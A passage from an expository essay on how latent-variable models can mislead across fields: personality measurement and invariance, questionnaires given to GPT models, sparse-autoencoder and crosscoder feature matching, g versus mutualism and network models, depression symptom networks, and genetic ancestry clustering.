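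Laajaj and colleagues doubt that culture is the main reason for the difference, because the countries were the same. They suspect the interviews instead. Differences between interviewers accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers on average, and for 9% in a Kenyan survey that assigned interviewers at random. But such differences can't explain the Tsimane self-ratings, because one man conducted all those interviews. Education didn't explain much either, since congruence was still 0.73 among survey respondents who had been to college. When some Colombian farmers answered on paper instead, the results improved only slightly, and the improvement may have been due to chance.

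Besides answering without an interviewer, the online volunteers differed from their interviewed compatriots in having sought out a personality test and in answering in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. Their results make it plausible that interviews can obscure the Big Five, but they don't show that the Big Five exist among the Tsimane. If defenders blame the measurement whenever the model fails, no result could count against the model. As Gurven and colleagues point out, no theory predicts that there should be five dimensions.

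### Measurement invariance

Even if the same factors appear in two groups, their scores may not be comparable. Psychologists check this by testing measurement invariance. They add an intercept to the factor model, so that a person's answer to item i is:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢf + eᵢ

The intercept τᵢ is the expected answer to item i from someone whose value on the factor f is zero, and λᵢ is the item's loading. The analyst first fits the same model to both groups, then forces the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts as well. If a step makes the fit clearly worse, the groups differ in the parameters that the analyst forced to be equal in that step.

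| Step | What has to be the same in both groups | What the researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which items load on which factor | Whether the same items go together |
| Metric invariance | The size of the loadings as well | How strongly the factor is related to other things, such as income |
| Scalar invariance | The intercepts as well | The groups' average scores |

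Suppose people in two countries are equally extraverted, but the translation of "talkative" sounds more flattering in one country, so the item's intercept is 3.5 there and 3.0 in the other. People in the first country will score half a point higher on the item on average. If the loadings differ, the same gap in extraversion could change answers by a full point in one country and half a point in the other.

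*Similar Personality Patterns Are Associated with Empathy in Four Different Countries* cites research in which the Big Five passed the configural step but neither of the later two. This result supports the claim that the same five groups of traits exist in those countries, but it doesn't justify ranking the countries by average extraversion.

### Human questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have also given personality questionnaires to language models and compared the scores with people's. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, tested whether the models' answers have the same factor structure as people's. They gave a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item scale of "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty, to 365 British people and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4). They collected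 401 responses from each model, varying the setting that controls how random its answers are.

One version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait scale had too little in common for factor analysis. On the HEXACO items, the expected factor model produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. It fitted the human data only moderately well, but an exploratory analysis of those data still grouped most items as expected. For both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items. Acquiescence could produce this pattern, because a model that agrees more in some runs than in others would change its answers to all the reverse-worded items together. Without a shared factor structure, Peereboom and colleagues could not test invariance.

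Average scores would have hidden the problem. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have seemed alarming, but its honesty-humility scores correlated at +0.41 with its psychopathy scores, compared with −0.57 in people. For the first version of GPT-4 the correlation was −0.24, negative as it was in people, so a researcher who looked only at these two scales might have concluded that the questionnaires worked.

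Peereboom and colleagues treated repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people, but those answers may be more like one person's answers on different days. Their result therefore doesn't show that language models lack stable dispositions. A sample of many different models, including newer ones, would be closer to the human sample.

### Matching features across networks

Researchers who compare SAEs on the same layer can match features by direction, but this doesn't work across models. An activation has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 768 in GPT-2, so cosine similarity between their features is undefined. Pythia-160M also has 768, but its first number has no particular relation to GPT-2's first number.

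Researchers can compare features from two models by running the same text through both and correlating the features' strengths token by token. If the models divide text into different tokens, the researchers have to align the tokens first. If two features are each active on 1,000 of a million tokens, always at the same strength, and share 700 of those tokens, they correlate at about 0.7. As with matches across seeds, a high correlation shows only that both features respond to the same text.

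In 2024, Lan and colleagues matched features by their activations and then compared how the matched features were arranged in each model. According to Lim and colleagues, Lan's group found similar feature spaces across models, especially in the middle layers, and Son and colleagues found shared representations in models of different sizes. A high similarity score can be misleading here too. Lim and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which Gröger and colleagues calibrated such measures against chance. This removed most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement, but inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in others.

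Lim and colleagues took their score for predicting which features recur across seeds, fitted on Pythia-70M, and tested it on larger models. In Pythia-410M it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 83% for a score fitted on that model. In GPT-2 the figures were 77% and 82%, but only after rescaling the statistics used in the score. Without rescaling, the score did worse than chance (41%), because one of the statistics varied 142 times as much in GPT-2. This is similar to a failure of metric invariance, where the same quantities matter in both groups but a unit means something different in each. The score's success across models shows that their stable features have similar statistics, but it doesn't show that the models have the same features.

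### Features that seemed unique to a chat model

Another approach is to train one dictionary on two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such a method, the crosscoder, in 2024. Its main use is to compare a base model, which developers have trained only to continue text, with the chat model they make from it by further training. Each feature has one strength for both models but a separate direction in each. If c and b are the lengths of its directions in the chat and base models, its score is:

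½ × (1 + (c − b) / max(c, b))

A score near 0.5 means the feature matters about equally in both models. A score of 1 means its direction in the base model has shrunk to zero. Researchers had interpreted such features as concepts the chat model learned in its extra training.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It found 3,176 features that scored above 0.9 on a measure of how specific a feature is to the chat model. Most of them were not specific to the chat model, but the sparsity penalty made them appear so.

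The penalty is proportional to the feature's strength times the sum of its two lengths, so it can erase a weak direction completely. Suppose a feature has strength 1, true lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and a penalty weight of 0.8. For each direction, training minimises (true length − learned length)² + 0.8 × learned length, which shortens the direction by 0.4, or to zero if its true length is less than 0.4. The learned lengths are then 0.6 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, and the score rises from 0.85 to 1 even though the base model has the feature.

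The penalty also does not favor one shared feature over two separate ones. A shared feature with strength 1 and both lengths equal to 1 adds 2α to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same tokens add α each, for the same total. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

They exposed both problems by calculating, for each supposedly chat-only feature, the amount of its chat direction that best helps to rebuild the base model's activations. This amount should be close to zero if the feature is truly specific to the chat model. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and instead limits the total number of active features across a batch of text. Two duplicates count twice toward this limit, so training favors a single shared feature. Most of the chat-only features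 from this crosscoder passed the check, including features for harmful requests and for false statements by the user.

Minder and colleagues also added the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features to the base model's activations, one half at a time, and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Near the start of an answer, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, a higher score did not mean a larger effect. Even the improved method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on different occasions. The study also covered mainly the middle layers of small models.

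### When recurrence is evidence

Minder and colleagues found effects similar to the crosscoder's error in crosscoders that other researchers had trained independently, and in Llama 3 models. So recurrence is evidence that a component is real only if the shared method and data can't explain it.

Personality research has the same problem, because a translated questionnaire keeps the structure of the original. According to Gurven and colleagues, openness appears more dependably when researchers translate an existing questionnaire than when they start from the local language's trait words, as lexical studies do. In Italy, translated questionnaires returned a neuroticism factor, but lexical studies did not. The lexical studies may have missed a real trait, since a language can lack adjectives for a trait that its speakers have. Still, agreement among ten countries is weaker evidence if they all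 answered translations of the same items than if researchers started from local trait words in each country.

Features from different neural networks can match just because the networks process the same text. Even untrained networks can yield features for single words, and two features for the same word would correlate almost perfectly because the word appears in the same places. Researchers therefore need to count the matches between untrained versions of the same models. Matches can also come from shared training text. The Pythia models all learned from the same collection, so a feature they share may be a real part of each network but absent from networks trained on other text.

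A stronger test is to predict where a feature should be missing. A model trained without any legal documents should have no learned feature for court citations. If an SAE trained on that model's activations for legal text returns one, the feature probably reflects the text or the SAE rather than anything the model learned about law.

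## Asking what caused the correlations: a common cause, a composite or a network

Psychologists have found positive correlations among mental tests across many populations and kinds of test, so the general factor recurs about as reliably as anything in their field. They still disagree about what causes the correlations. One property of a person might raise or lower all the scores, the tests might draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, or different abilities might help each other develop. Factor analysis can return the same general factor in all three cases.

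### Common causes, composites and networks

In reflective measurement, the latent variable causes the indicators. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of several thermometers of mediocre quality. If someone reads them all in many different places, the readings will correlate because temperature affects every thermometer, and a factor analysis will recover the temperature. Each reading xᵢ follows the usual factor model, with the factor f as its cause:

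xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

In formative measurement, the indicators make up the variable. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a score that researchers calculate from income, education and occupation:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Whoever builds the index chooses the weights w. A pay rise increases a person's status score because income is part of it, but the score does not affect anyone's pay.

In a network, the indicators affect one another and there may be no further variable behind them:

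xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here Kᵢ is the part of xᵢ that doesn't depend on the other indicators, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of indicator j's effect on indicator i.

A researcher can often tell a reflective measure from a formative one by asking what would happen if one indicator were removed. Removing one of five thermometers makes the estimate a little less precise, but it is still an estimate of temperature. Removing income from an index of socioeconomic status changes what the index measures, and a rich person who left school at sixteen would rank much lower on it.

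The indicators of a common cause also have to correlate with each other if their loadings are sizeable, but the indicators of a composite need not. For example, a researcher could measure the stress in someone's year by counting events such as a bereavement, a divorce and the loss of a job. These events may be almost unrelated, but each adds to the total, so it would be a mistake to discard the ones that correlate poorly with the rest, though doing so would be sensible with thermometers.

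| Question | Common cause | Composite | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the indicators have to correlate? | Yes, if they have sizeable loadings | No | Usually, if they affect each other strongly enough |
| Can a researcher swap one indicator for another? | Yes, for one with a similar loading | No, because this changes the definition | Not in general, because each has its own effects |
| What happens if the researcher leaves one out? | The estimate becomes less precise | The index measures something else | The others may seem to affect each other directly when they don't |
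| What happens if something changes only one indicator? | The others stay the same | The index changes, but the other indicators needn't | The change spreads to the indicators it affects |

Mental tests look more like thermometers than like parts of an index. Spearman thought almost any varied set of tests would measure the same g, an idea he called the indifference of the indicator. In 2004 Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues gave the same adults three batteries of tests and found that the three general factors correlated almost perfectly. That is strong evidence that g isn't just an index of whichever tests a psychologist chose. However, overlapping abilities or a network could also make tests correlate and be interchangeable.

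### Thomson's sampling model

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can fit Spearman's model even when no general factor produced them. He made artificial scores by throwing dice and counted some throws towards more than one test. From this he developed a theory that the mind contains a very large number of small, independent processes, often called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. In his theory, two tests correlate because they use some of the same bonds.

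If all bonds matter equally, the correlation between two tests is the number of bonds they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of bonds each uses. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds. Vocabulary uses a random 640 of them, arithmetic 490, puzzles 360 and memory 250. Vocabulary and arithmetic share about 314 (64% of 490), so they correlate at 314 / √(640 × 490) = 0.56. Vocabulary and puzzles share about 230 and correlate at 0.48.

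A single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would produce the same correlations, because two tests that sample fractions p and q of the bonds at random correlate on average at √p × √q. Each test's loading is therefore the square root of the fraction of bonds it uses, and a high g loading would then mean that a test uses many bonds. Only about 28 of the 1,000 bonds would contribute to all four tests.

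*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises three objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to the idea that tests correlate because they share bonds. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should use few bonds. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas losing shared bonds should affect many tests.

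The objections are weaker than they look because nobody can count the bonds a test uses, and a test that seems narrow to a psychologist may require many processes. But because bonds can't be counted, the theory is also hard to refute. A defender can always infer from a correlation between two tests that they share bonds. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) add that the findings behind the objections may not be robust.

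Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific version, process overlap theory, in 2016. They distinguish processes specific to one kind of task, such as mentally rotating a shape, from executive processes, such as controlling attention, that many kinds of task require. Executive processes can act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the instructions will fail a spatial puzzle even if she is good at rotating shapes. In this theory, g is a composite that reflects mainly executive processes, and no single one of them has to contribute to every test. An executive process that did contribute to every test, and accounted for most of the correlations, would be hard to distinguish from a common cause.

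### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities correlate because they help each other develop. For instance, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn new strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The researchers compare this to lakes. If lakes with clear water also tended to have more kinds of fish and plants, a factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality, but ecologists could explain it by the effects that water, fish and plants have on each other.

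They called the theory mutualism and adapted its growth equation from models of animal populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The level of ability i is xᵢ, and aᵢ determines how fast it grows. The limit Kᵢ is set by the person's resources for that ability, such as the size or speed of the relevant brain systems. Without the sum at the end, the ability would grow quickly at first and then level off at Kᵢ. The sum adds the growth that comes from the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j boosts ability i. People differ in their resources, but M is the same for everyone.

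Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ then leaves Kᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ = 0, which is the network equation from above. For all the abilities together, the solution is:

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

Suppose there are three abilities, every coupling is 0.2, and the three resources are independent with equal variance. The solution for the first ability is x₁ = 1.11K₁ + 0.28K₂ + 0.28K₃, and the other two follow the same pattern. Each ability depends on its own resource and the other two in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. If the weights are rescaled to 4, 1 and 1 and each resource has variance 1, each ability has variance 4² + 1² + 1² = 18, and any two abilities have covariance (4 × 1) + (1 × 4) + (1 × 1) = 9. All three correlations are exactly 9/18 = 0.5.

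A single factor with three loadings of 0.71 reproduces these correlations perfectly, although the example contains no common cause. A perfect fit is easy to get with three tests because there are as many loadings as correlations. But with four abilities and the same couplings, all six correlations are 0.67, so Spearman's tetrad differences are zero and one factor still fits perfectly.

The sum of the three abilities is 1.67 times the sum of the three resources, so the general factor score is a composite of the resources, even though the reflective equation fits the data. Two people can have the same score, one because of high resources for memory and the other because of high resources for language.

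Van der Maas and colleagues checked the theory by simulating 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the resources were independent and there were no couplings, there was no general factor. Setting every coupling to 0.05 produced correlations close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted well. The results were nearly the same when they removed the couplings and made the resources correlate at 0.5, as the resources might if g existed. When they divided the abilities into four groups, with couplings of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them, they obtained four correlated factors with a general factor above them, much as psychologists find in real test batteries. A few negative couplings made little difference.

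The simulations show that mutualism could produce the correlations without g. The researchers chose the couplings instead of measuring them, so the simulations can't establish that mutualism is the right explanation.

### Factor models and networks that fit equally well

Statisticians have proved that the problem extends well beyond these examples. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, studied data in which every answer has two possible values, such as right or wrong. Suppose we code the answers as +1 and −1 and write s for their sum. In a simple network in which all items affect each other equally, the probability of a set of answers is proportional to e^(s²/2), apart from each item's own tendency towards one answer. The following identity turns the network into a latent variable model:

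e^(s²/2) = the average of e^(sθ), where θ has a standard normal distribution

The term e^(sθ) is a product of separate terms, e^(x₁θ) × e^(x₂θ) and so on, one for each answer. The answers are therefore independent given θ, as a latent variable model with a single factor requires. The network was built without a latent variable, but it gives every possible set of answers the same probability as this latent variable model does, so collecting more answers of the same kind can't help a researcher choose between the two.

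Kruis and Maris found a third equivalent explanation, in which the researcher has selected cases by something that the variables jointly affect. Suppose someone tosses two coins many times but records only the tosses on which the coins match. The recorded results correlate perfectly, although neither coin affects the other and nothing affects both.

A network with couplings of different strengths also has an equivalent latent variable model, but that model may need almost as many factors as there are items. Riet van Bork and colleagues therefore argue in *Latent Variable Models and Networks* that the equivalence matters less in practice than it seems. Psychologists who believe in g propose one factor or a few, while those who believe in a network usually expect many pairs of items to have no direct effect on each other. These hypotheses make different predictions, especially about partial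 correlations.

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after the analyst has allowed for others. For variables i and j, allowing for z, it is:

r(ij·z) = (rᵢⱼ − rᵢz rⱼz) / √((1 − rᵢz²)(1 − rⱼz²))

Suppose insomnia causes fatigue and fatigue causes poor concentration, with a correlation of 0.6 at each step. Insomnia and poor concentration then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and their partial correlation, allowing for fatigue, is zero. If all three symptoms instead had a single common cause, the partial correlation could be zero only if fatigue measured that cause without error. Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp proved in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2018) that, with a single common cause, the partial correlation always lies between zero and the ordinary one. In a network it can fall outside that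 range. Worry and pain might each correlate at 0.6 with insomnia but at only 0.1 with each other, which gives a partial correlation of −0.41, allowing for insomnia.

Van Bork and colleagues turned this into a test. They count the partial correlations that break the rules for one factor and simulate how many to expect from the best-fitting one-factor model and from the best-fitting network with missing links. But the test can't detect every network. In the mutualism example with three abilities, the ordinary correlations are 0.5 and the partial correlations are 0.33, which a one-factor model would also produce.

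Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020), in *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, fitted several models to the 15 subtests of the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults. The network fit better than a model with g above four narrower factors, scoring 0.037 against 0.056 on a common measure of misfit. It also did better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

A comparison between network and factor models can easily be unfair. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* did not directly compare its networks with its factor models, because a program had chosen the networks' links to suit the data, while the researchers had fixed the structure of the factor models beforehand. A fairer method is to choose the links in one sample and test them in another. Even then, if the network fit better, that would be evidence against the particular factor model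 tested, but not against every theory with a common cause.

### Evidence from development, injury and genes

Because the correlations at one point in time can't settle the matter, psychologists have looked at how abilities change. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*. They tested 566 of them again, on average about a year and a half later. In simplified form, their model of a person's improvement in reasoning was:

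gain in reasoning = a + b × (earlier reasoning) + c × (earlier vocabulary)

A second equation predicted the gain in vocabulary in the same way. Mutualism implies that c is positive in both equations. According to the older investment theory, people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should predict gains in vocabulary, but vocabulary should not predict gains in reasoning. Kievit and colleagues found effects in both directions, and mutualism fitted the data better than either the investment theory or their model of g.

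This is the most direct evidence for mutualism so far, but g can explain it too. Both tests measure g imperfectly, so a person's vocabulary score contains some information about her g that her reasoning score misses. If people with higher g also learn faster, vocabulary will predict gains in reasoning without causing them. Schooling could have a similar effect. An experiment that improved people's vocabulary and then measured their reasoning would be more convincing.

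Mutualism can also be tested in younger children. The abilities in the model start out uncorrelated, so the general factor should become stronger as children grow. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), Gilles Gignac measured the factor's strength in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. It increased only slightly up to about age ten, and much of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, although he acknowledged important limitations. The result counts against the theory but does not refute it, because much of the relevant growth could happen before age two and a half. To make a firmer prediction, van der Maas and his colleagues would need to specify how fast the couplings take effect.

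Jensen used brain damage as an argument against Thomson, but it may be a bigger problem for mutualism. In 2021 John Protzko and Roberto Colom reviewed the effects of damage to small areas of the cortex and concluded that it usually causes local deficits rather than a decline in all abilities. In the mutualism example with three abilities, by contrast, a permanent loss of 1 unit of the first resource would eventually lower the first ability by 1.11 and the others by 0.28 each. Protzko and Colom thought the evidence fitted Thomson's bonds, or a model with g and separate specific abilities, better than a network of connected abilities. A defender of mutualism could answer that abilities strengthen each other as they grow in childhood but don't depend on each other afterwards. That would fit the evidence from injuries but make the theory harder to test in adults.

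Training studies are similarly hard to interpret. Practice on one task often does little for unrelated tasks, but Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) argue that mutualism needs only weak couplings between some abilities. With 16 abilities and every coupling at 0.05, improving one ability's resource raises each other ability by a sixth as much as it raises that one. A short training study could easily miss such an effect, particularly if the training improves only people's test technique.

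The evidence on schooling also supports both views of g. Education raises scores on particular abilities, but statistical models don't show a direct effect on g. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* explains that if g is a cause, this result suggests education doesn't change it. But if g only summarises abilities that affect each other, education could never act on it directly.

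Genetic studies give defenders of g some of their best evidence. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues analysed DNA data and seven cognitive tests from the UK Biobank, a large health study. On average, a single genetic factor accounted for a little under 60% of the genetic variance in a test, though the share varied widely between tests. But mutualism also predicts shared genetic effects, since a gene that increases the resources for memory will indirectly help every ability that memory supports. If g is the common cause, a gene that acts through it should affect the tests in proportion to their g loadings, whereas under mutualism a gene for one resource should have its largest effect on the matching ability. Individual genetic effects on test scores are so small that researchers need enormous samples to distinguish these patterns.

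### The best case for g

Defenders of g can accept that other models fit the data and still argue that theirs explains them better. One property would explain why different batteries give almost the same general factor, why so much genetic influence is shared, and why a single factor accounts for so much of what different tests have in common. Gignac has argued that mutualism makes the last of these a coincidence, because the couplings would have to be arranged in just the right way. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan dispute his argument, and the simulations with unequal and even negative couplings suggest that the arrangement doesn't have to be very precise.

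The factor g could also be a property of the whole brain, such as how efficiently its cells communicate, so its defenders don't have to find it in one place. If so, damage to a small area would leave g mostly intact, and training on a single task would hardly change it.

The main weakness of this case is that psychologists still haven't agreed on what the property is after a century of research. Brain size, processing speed and working memory are all related to test scores, but none is generally accepted as the cause. Mutualism has a similar gap, because researchers have estimated only a few of the many couplings it needs. The explanations can also be combined. Tests may share some processes, some abilities may help others, and a few general properties of the brain may affect them all, in which case g would be partly a cause and partly a composite. This mixture fits the evidence better than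 any of the three explanations alone, but a mixture is also easier to match to almost any evidence.

### Symptom networks in depression

The same dispute has more practical consequences in psychiatry. If depression is a common cause, it produces insomnia, fatigue, worry and poor concentration, and a doctor should treat the underlying illness. If depression is a network, insomnia may cause fatigue, fatigue may make it harder to concentrate, and poor concentration may lead to worry and more insomnia. "Depression" would then describe a group of symptoms that sustain each other.

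Van Bork and colleagues explain how a treatment could distinguish these theories. Suppose a doctor prescribes sleeping pills that directly affect only the patient's sleep. If depression is a common cause, the other symptoms should not change. If it is a network, the symptoms closest to insomnia should improve most. A real treatment might also affect the common cause, but then all the symptoms should improve in proportion to their loadings.

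Most studies have no such treatment and estimate the network from partial correlations. They draw a link, called an edge, between two symptoms that still correlate after controlling for all the others. A single common cause also produces edges, so an edge isn't necessarily a direct effect. In the example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, and at 0.45 after controlling for puzzles. Puzzles measure the factor imperfectly, so controlling for them removes only part of its influence.

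In 2017 Miriam Forbes and colleagues argued that many of these edges don't replicate. They compared networks of depression and anxiety symptoms, including some from an American and an Australian survey, and found that many details differed. They also suspected that partial correlations discard the variance that symptoms share, which may be the most important part. Denny Borsboom and colleagues reanalysed the data the same year and concluded that the networks replicated well.

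The two groups disagreed partly because one asked whether the networks were similar overall and the other asked whether individual edges replicated. A network of 16 symptoms has 120 possible edges, and a few strong ones can make two networks look very similar even if many weak ones appear in only one of them. For example, a true partial correlation of 0.05 will reach the usual level of statistical significance in only about a third of samples of 1,000 people. Two such studies would disagree about this edge almost half of the time, even if their populations were identical. High overall similarity is good evidence that the general pattern recurs, but a doctor who wants to know which symptom to treat needs the individual edges to be reliable.

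In *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020), Lourens Waldorp and Maarten Marsman answered the objection that partial correlations remove the variance symptoms share. Data from a single common cause give a network in which every symptom is linked to every other. If partial correlations removed everything the symptoms share, that network would have no edges. Their reply defends the method, but it also confirms that a densely connected network is no evidence against a common cause.

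Studying only diagnosed patients can also change the correlations between symptoms. Doctors diagnose depression by counting symptoms, so researchers who study only these patients have selected them by their symptoms, and selection can change correlations, as it did with the coins. Among patients who barely qualify, for instance, someone without one symptom must have more of the others, which lowers the correlations.

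### Three possible sources of a feature

In a sparse autoencoder, the decoder is a reflective equation and the encoder is a formative one. The decoder has the form of a factor model, with the numbers in an activation as indicators, the feature strengths as latent variables and the dictionary's directions as loadings. The encoder calculates each feature strength from a weighted sum of the same numbers, and in that respect a feature is a composite, like socioeconomic status.

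Neither equation describes how the language model produced the activation. The model computes the activation before the SAE calculates any feature strengths, so those strengths can't have caused it, but they might correspond to something that did. The layers of a transformer add lists of numbers to the activation as they process a token. If one part of the network detects that a passage is about law and adds a fixed direction to the activation in proportion to how strongly it detects this, that one variable will change many of the activation's numbers together, and an SAE that learned the direction would have found a common cause.

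But a feature can also reflect a regularity in the text, as features from untrained networks can. A feature for court citations might record only that certain words and abbreviations are present.

A feature can also result from a distributed computation, in which several processes contribute to an activation and none represents the concept the feature seems to stand for. Suppose a network has one process for names, one for dates and one for abbreviations. Each adds a direction to the activation at right angles to the other two, and in the training text all three are mostly active together, on citations. As with the coloured shapes, the sparsity penalty is lower if a single feature covers the combination, so the SAE will tend to learn a "citation" feature even though no part of the network computes "citation" as a variable.

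This is closer to Thomson's model than to mutualism. The features in one layer can overlap, because the same small process may contribute to many of them. But they can't strengthen each other as growing abilities might, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while a transformer processes one token.

| Source of the feature | What happens on a court citation | What would support this explanation |
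|---|---|---|
| A variable the network computes and uses | Earlier layers combine several clues into one signal, and later layers use that signal to predict legal text | The feature responds to citations in unfamiliar formats, and later layers respond to the whole signal rather than to its parts |
| A regularity in the text | The activation preserves information about words that often occur in citations | An untrained network gives a matching feature, and the feature follows the words even when they aren't part of a citation |
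| A trace of distributed computation | Processes for names, dates and abbreviations all contribute | The contributions separate in unusual text, and later layers use them one at a time |

All three sources can produce the same activations on the training text, so good reconstruction doesn't show which one is responsible. Finding that the feature affects the network's output doesn't settle which one it is either. In the example with three processes, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to each of the three directions, so amplifying the "citation" feature will change what a later layer does even if that layer uses only the information about dates.

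Researchers can still investigate these possibilities more directly than psychologists can investigate g. They can write text in which names, dates and abbreviations don't occur together, and trace which parts of the network add to a direction and which read from it. Thomson couldn't count the bonds that an arithmetic test uses, but anyone can search the weights of an open language model for its equivalent of bonds. This is difficult because there are so many weights, and a process spread over thousands of them may not have an obvious boundary.

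## How sampling and the number of components shape the answer: genetic ancestry

Different causes can also produce the same estimate of a person's ancestry. Geneticists often study ancestry with STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE, two programs that divide each person's genome among several source populations. The results depend on whom the researchers sampled and how many populations they told the program to use. This matters outside genetics because some readers took one set of results as evidence that humans divide naturally into races.

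### How the programs divide a genome

At many places in the genome, people carry different versions of the same stretch of DNA, called alleles. Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly (2000), in *Inference of population structure using multilocus genotype data*, introduced the model behind STRUCTURE. It assumes K source populations, each with its own frequency for every allele. If qₖ is the share of a person's genome that comes from population k, and pₖ is the frequency of an allele in that population, the person's expected frequency of the allele is:

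f = Σₖ qₖpₖ

Suppose a woman gets 80% of her genome from one population, where an allele has a frequency of 0.9, and 20% from another, where its frequency is 0.1. She has two copies of that stretch of DNA, one from each parent, and each has a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 chance of being this allele. She would therefore carry 1.48 copies of the allele on average, compared with 1.8 for someone whose genome came entirely from the first population. It takes more than one allele to distinguish these two people, but hundreds are enough.

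The program estimates both the shares and the frequencies from the alleles alone, much as a topic model estimates mixtures and topics from word counts. Researchers usually draw the result as one bar per person, divided into K coloured segments whose lengths are the person's shares. According to *Inferring ancestry from population genomic data and its applications*, ADMIXTURE uses the same model as STRUCTURE but looks for the single set of values that makes the data most likely.

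The model suits some histories well. *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots* (Lawson, van Dorp and Falush, 2018) gives African Americans as the example that originally motivated the model. Their West African and European ancestors lived largely apart for tens of thousands of years and mixed within the last few hundred. When researchers ran STRUCTURE with K = 2 on West Africans, Europeans and African Americans, it assigned the African Americans an average of 18% European ancestry, with large differences between individuals. Lawson and colleagues consider this estimate reasonably accurate because the model assumes the same two phases, separation followed by mixing.

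### Five clusters and the idea of race

In 2002 the geneticist Noah Rosenberg and colleagues applied STRUCTURE to 1,056 people from 52 populations around the world, using 377 places in the genome. They didn't give the program anyone's place of origin. When they set the number of clusters, K, to five, the clusters largely matched major geographic regions, although some people from near the boundaries between regions belonged partly to two clusters.

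According to *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity Within and Among Continents* (Serre and Pääbo, 2004), many people read the result as evidence that human genetic diversity comes in separate units. Some people have interpreted such units as genetic support for races. Yet Rosenberg's group had also found that differences among people within the same population made up 93–95% of genetic variation. STRUCTURE could still sort people by region because it combined small differences in allele frequency at hundreds of places in the genome.

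Five was also only one of the values of K that the group tried:

| K | Main clusters in the 2002 study |
|---|---|
| 2 | One centred on Africa and one on the Americas |
| 3 | Africa; Europe with western and central Asia; East Asia with the Americas |
| 4 | The Americas separate from East Asia |
| 5 | Oceania also becomes separate |
| 6 | The Kalash, a small isolated people in north-west Pakistan, also become separate |

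Serre and Pääbo pointed out that the Kalash are not a major division of the human species. Anyone who treats the five clusters as races therefore needs a reason to stop at five. The match with continents can't be that reason if the clusters are supposed to be independent evidence for continental races.

### Gradients or clusters

Serre and Pääbo suspected that the clusters looked separate because of gaps in the sampling. If researchers collect DNA in Norway, Nigeria and Japan but nowhere in between, a smooth genetic gradient will look like three groups. They compared two small samples using 20 genetic markers and K = 2. The first contained 89 people from 15 populations. STRUCTURE split them into Africans and non-Africans, and 83% of them had at least 85% of their ancestry assigned to one cluster. The second contained 90 people from 52 populations, chosen to reflect how humans are distributed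 geographically. In that sample, everyone came out as a roughly even mixture of both clusters.

Serre and Pääbo also took up to five people from each of the 52 populations in Rosenberg's data, 261 in all. In the STRUCTURE results, most people were now mixtures of two or three source populations, and the shares changed gradually with geography, for example from western Europe to Southeast Asia. But Serre and Pääbo had also dropped an assumption made by Rosenberg's group, that the source populations have similar allele frequencies because they descend from common ancestors. When they restored it for the same 261 people, the continental clusters came back, so the sampling alone had not removed them.

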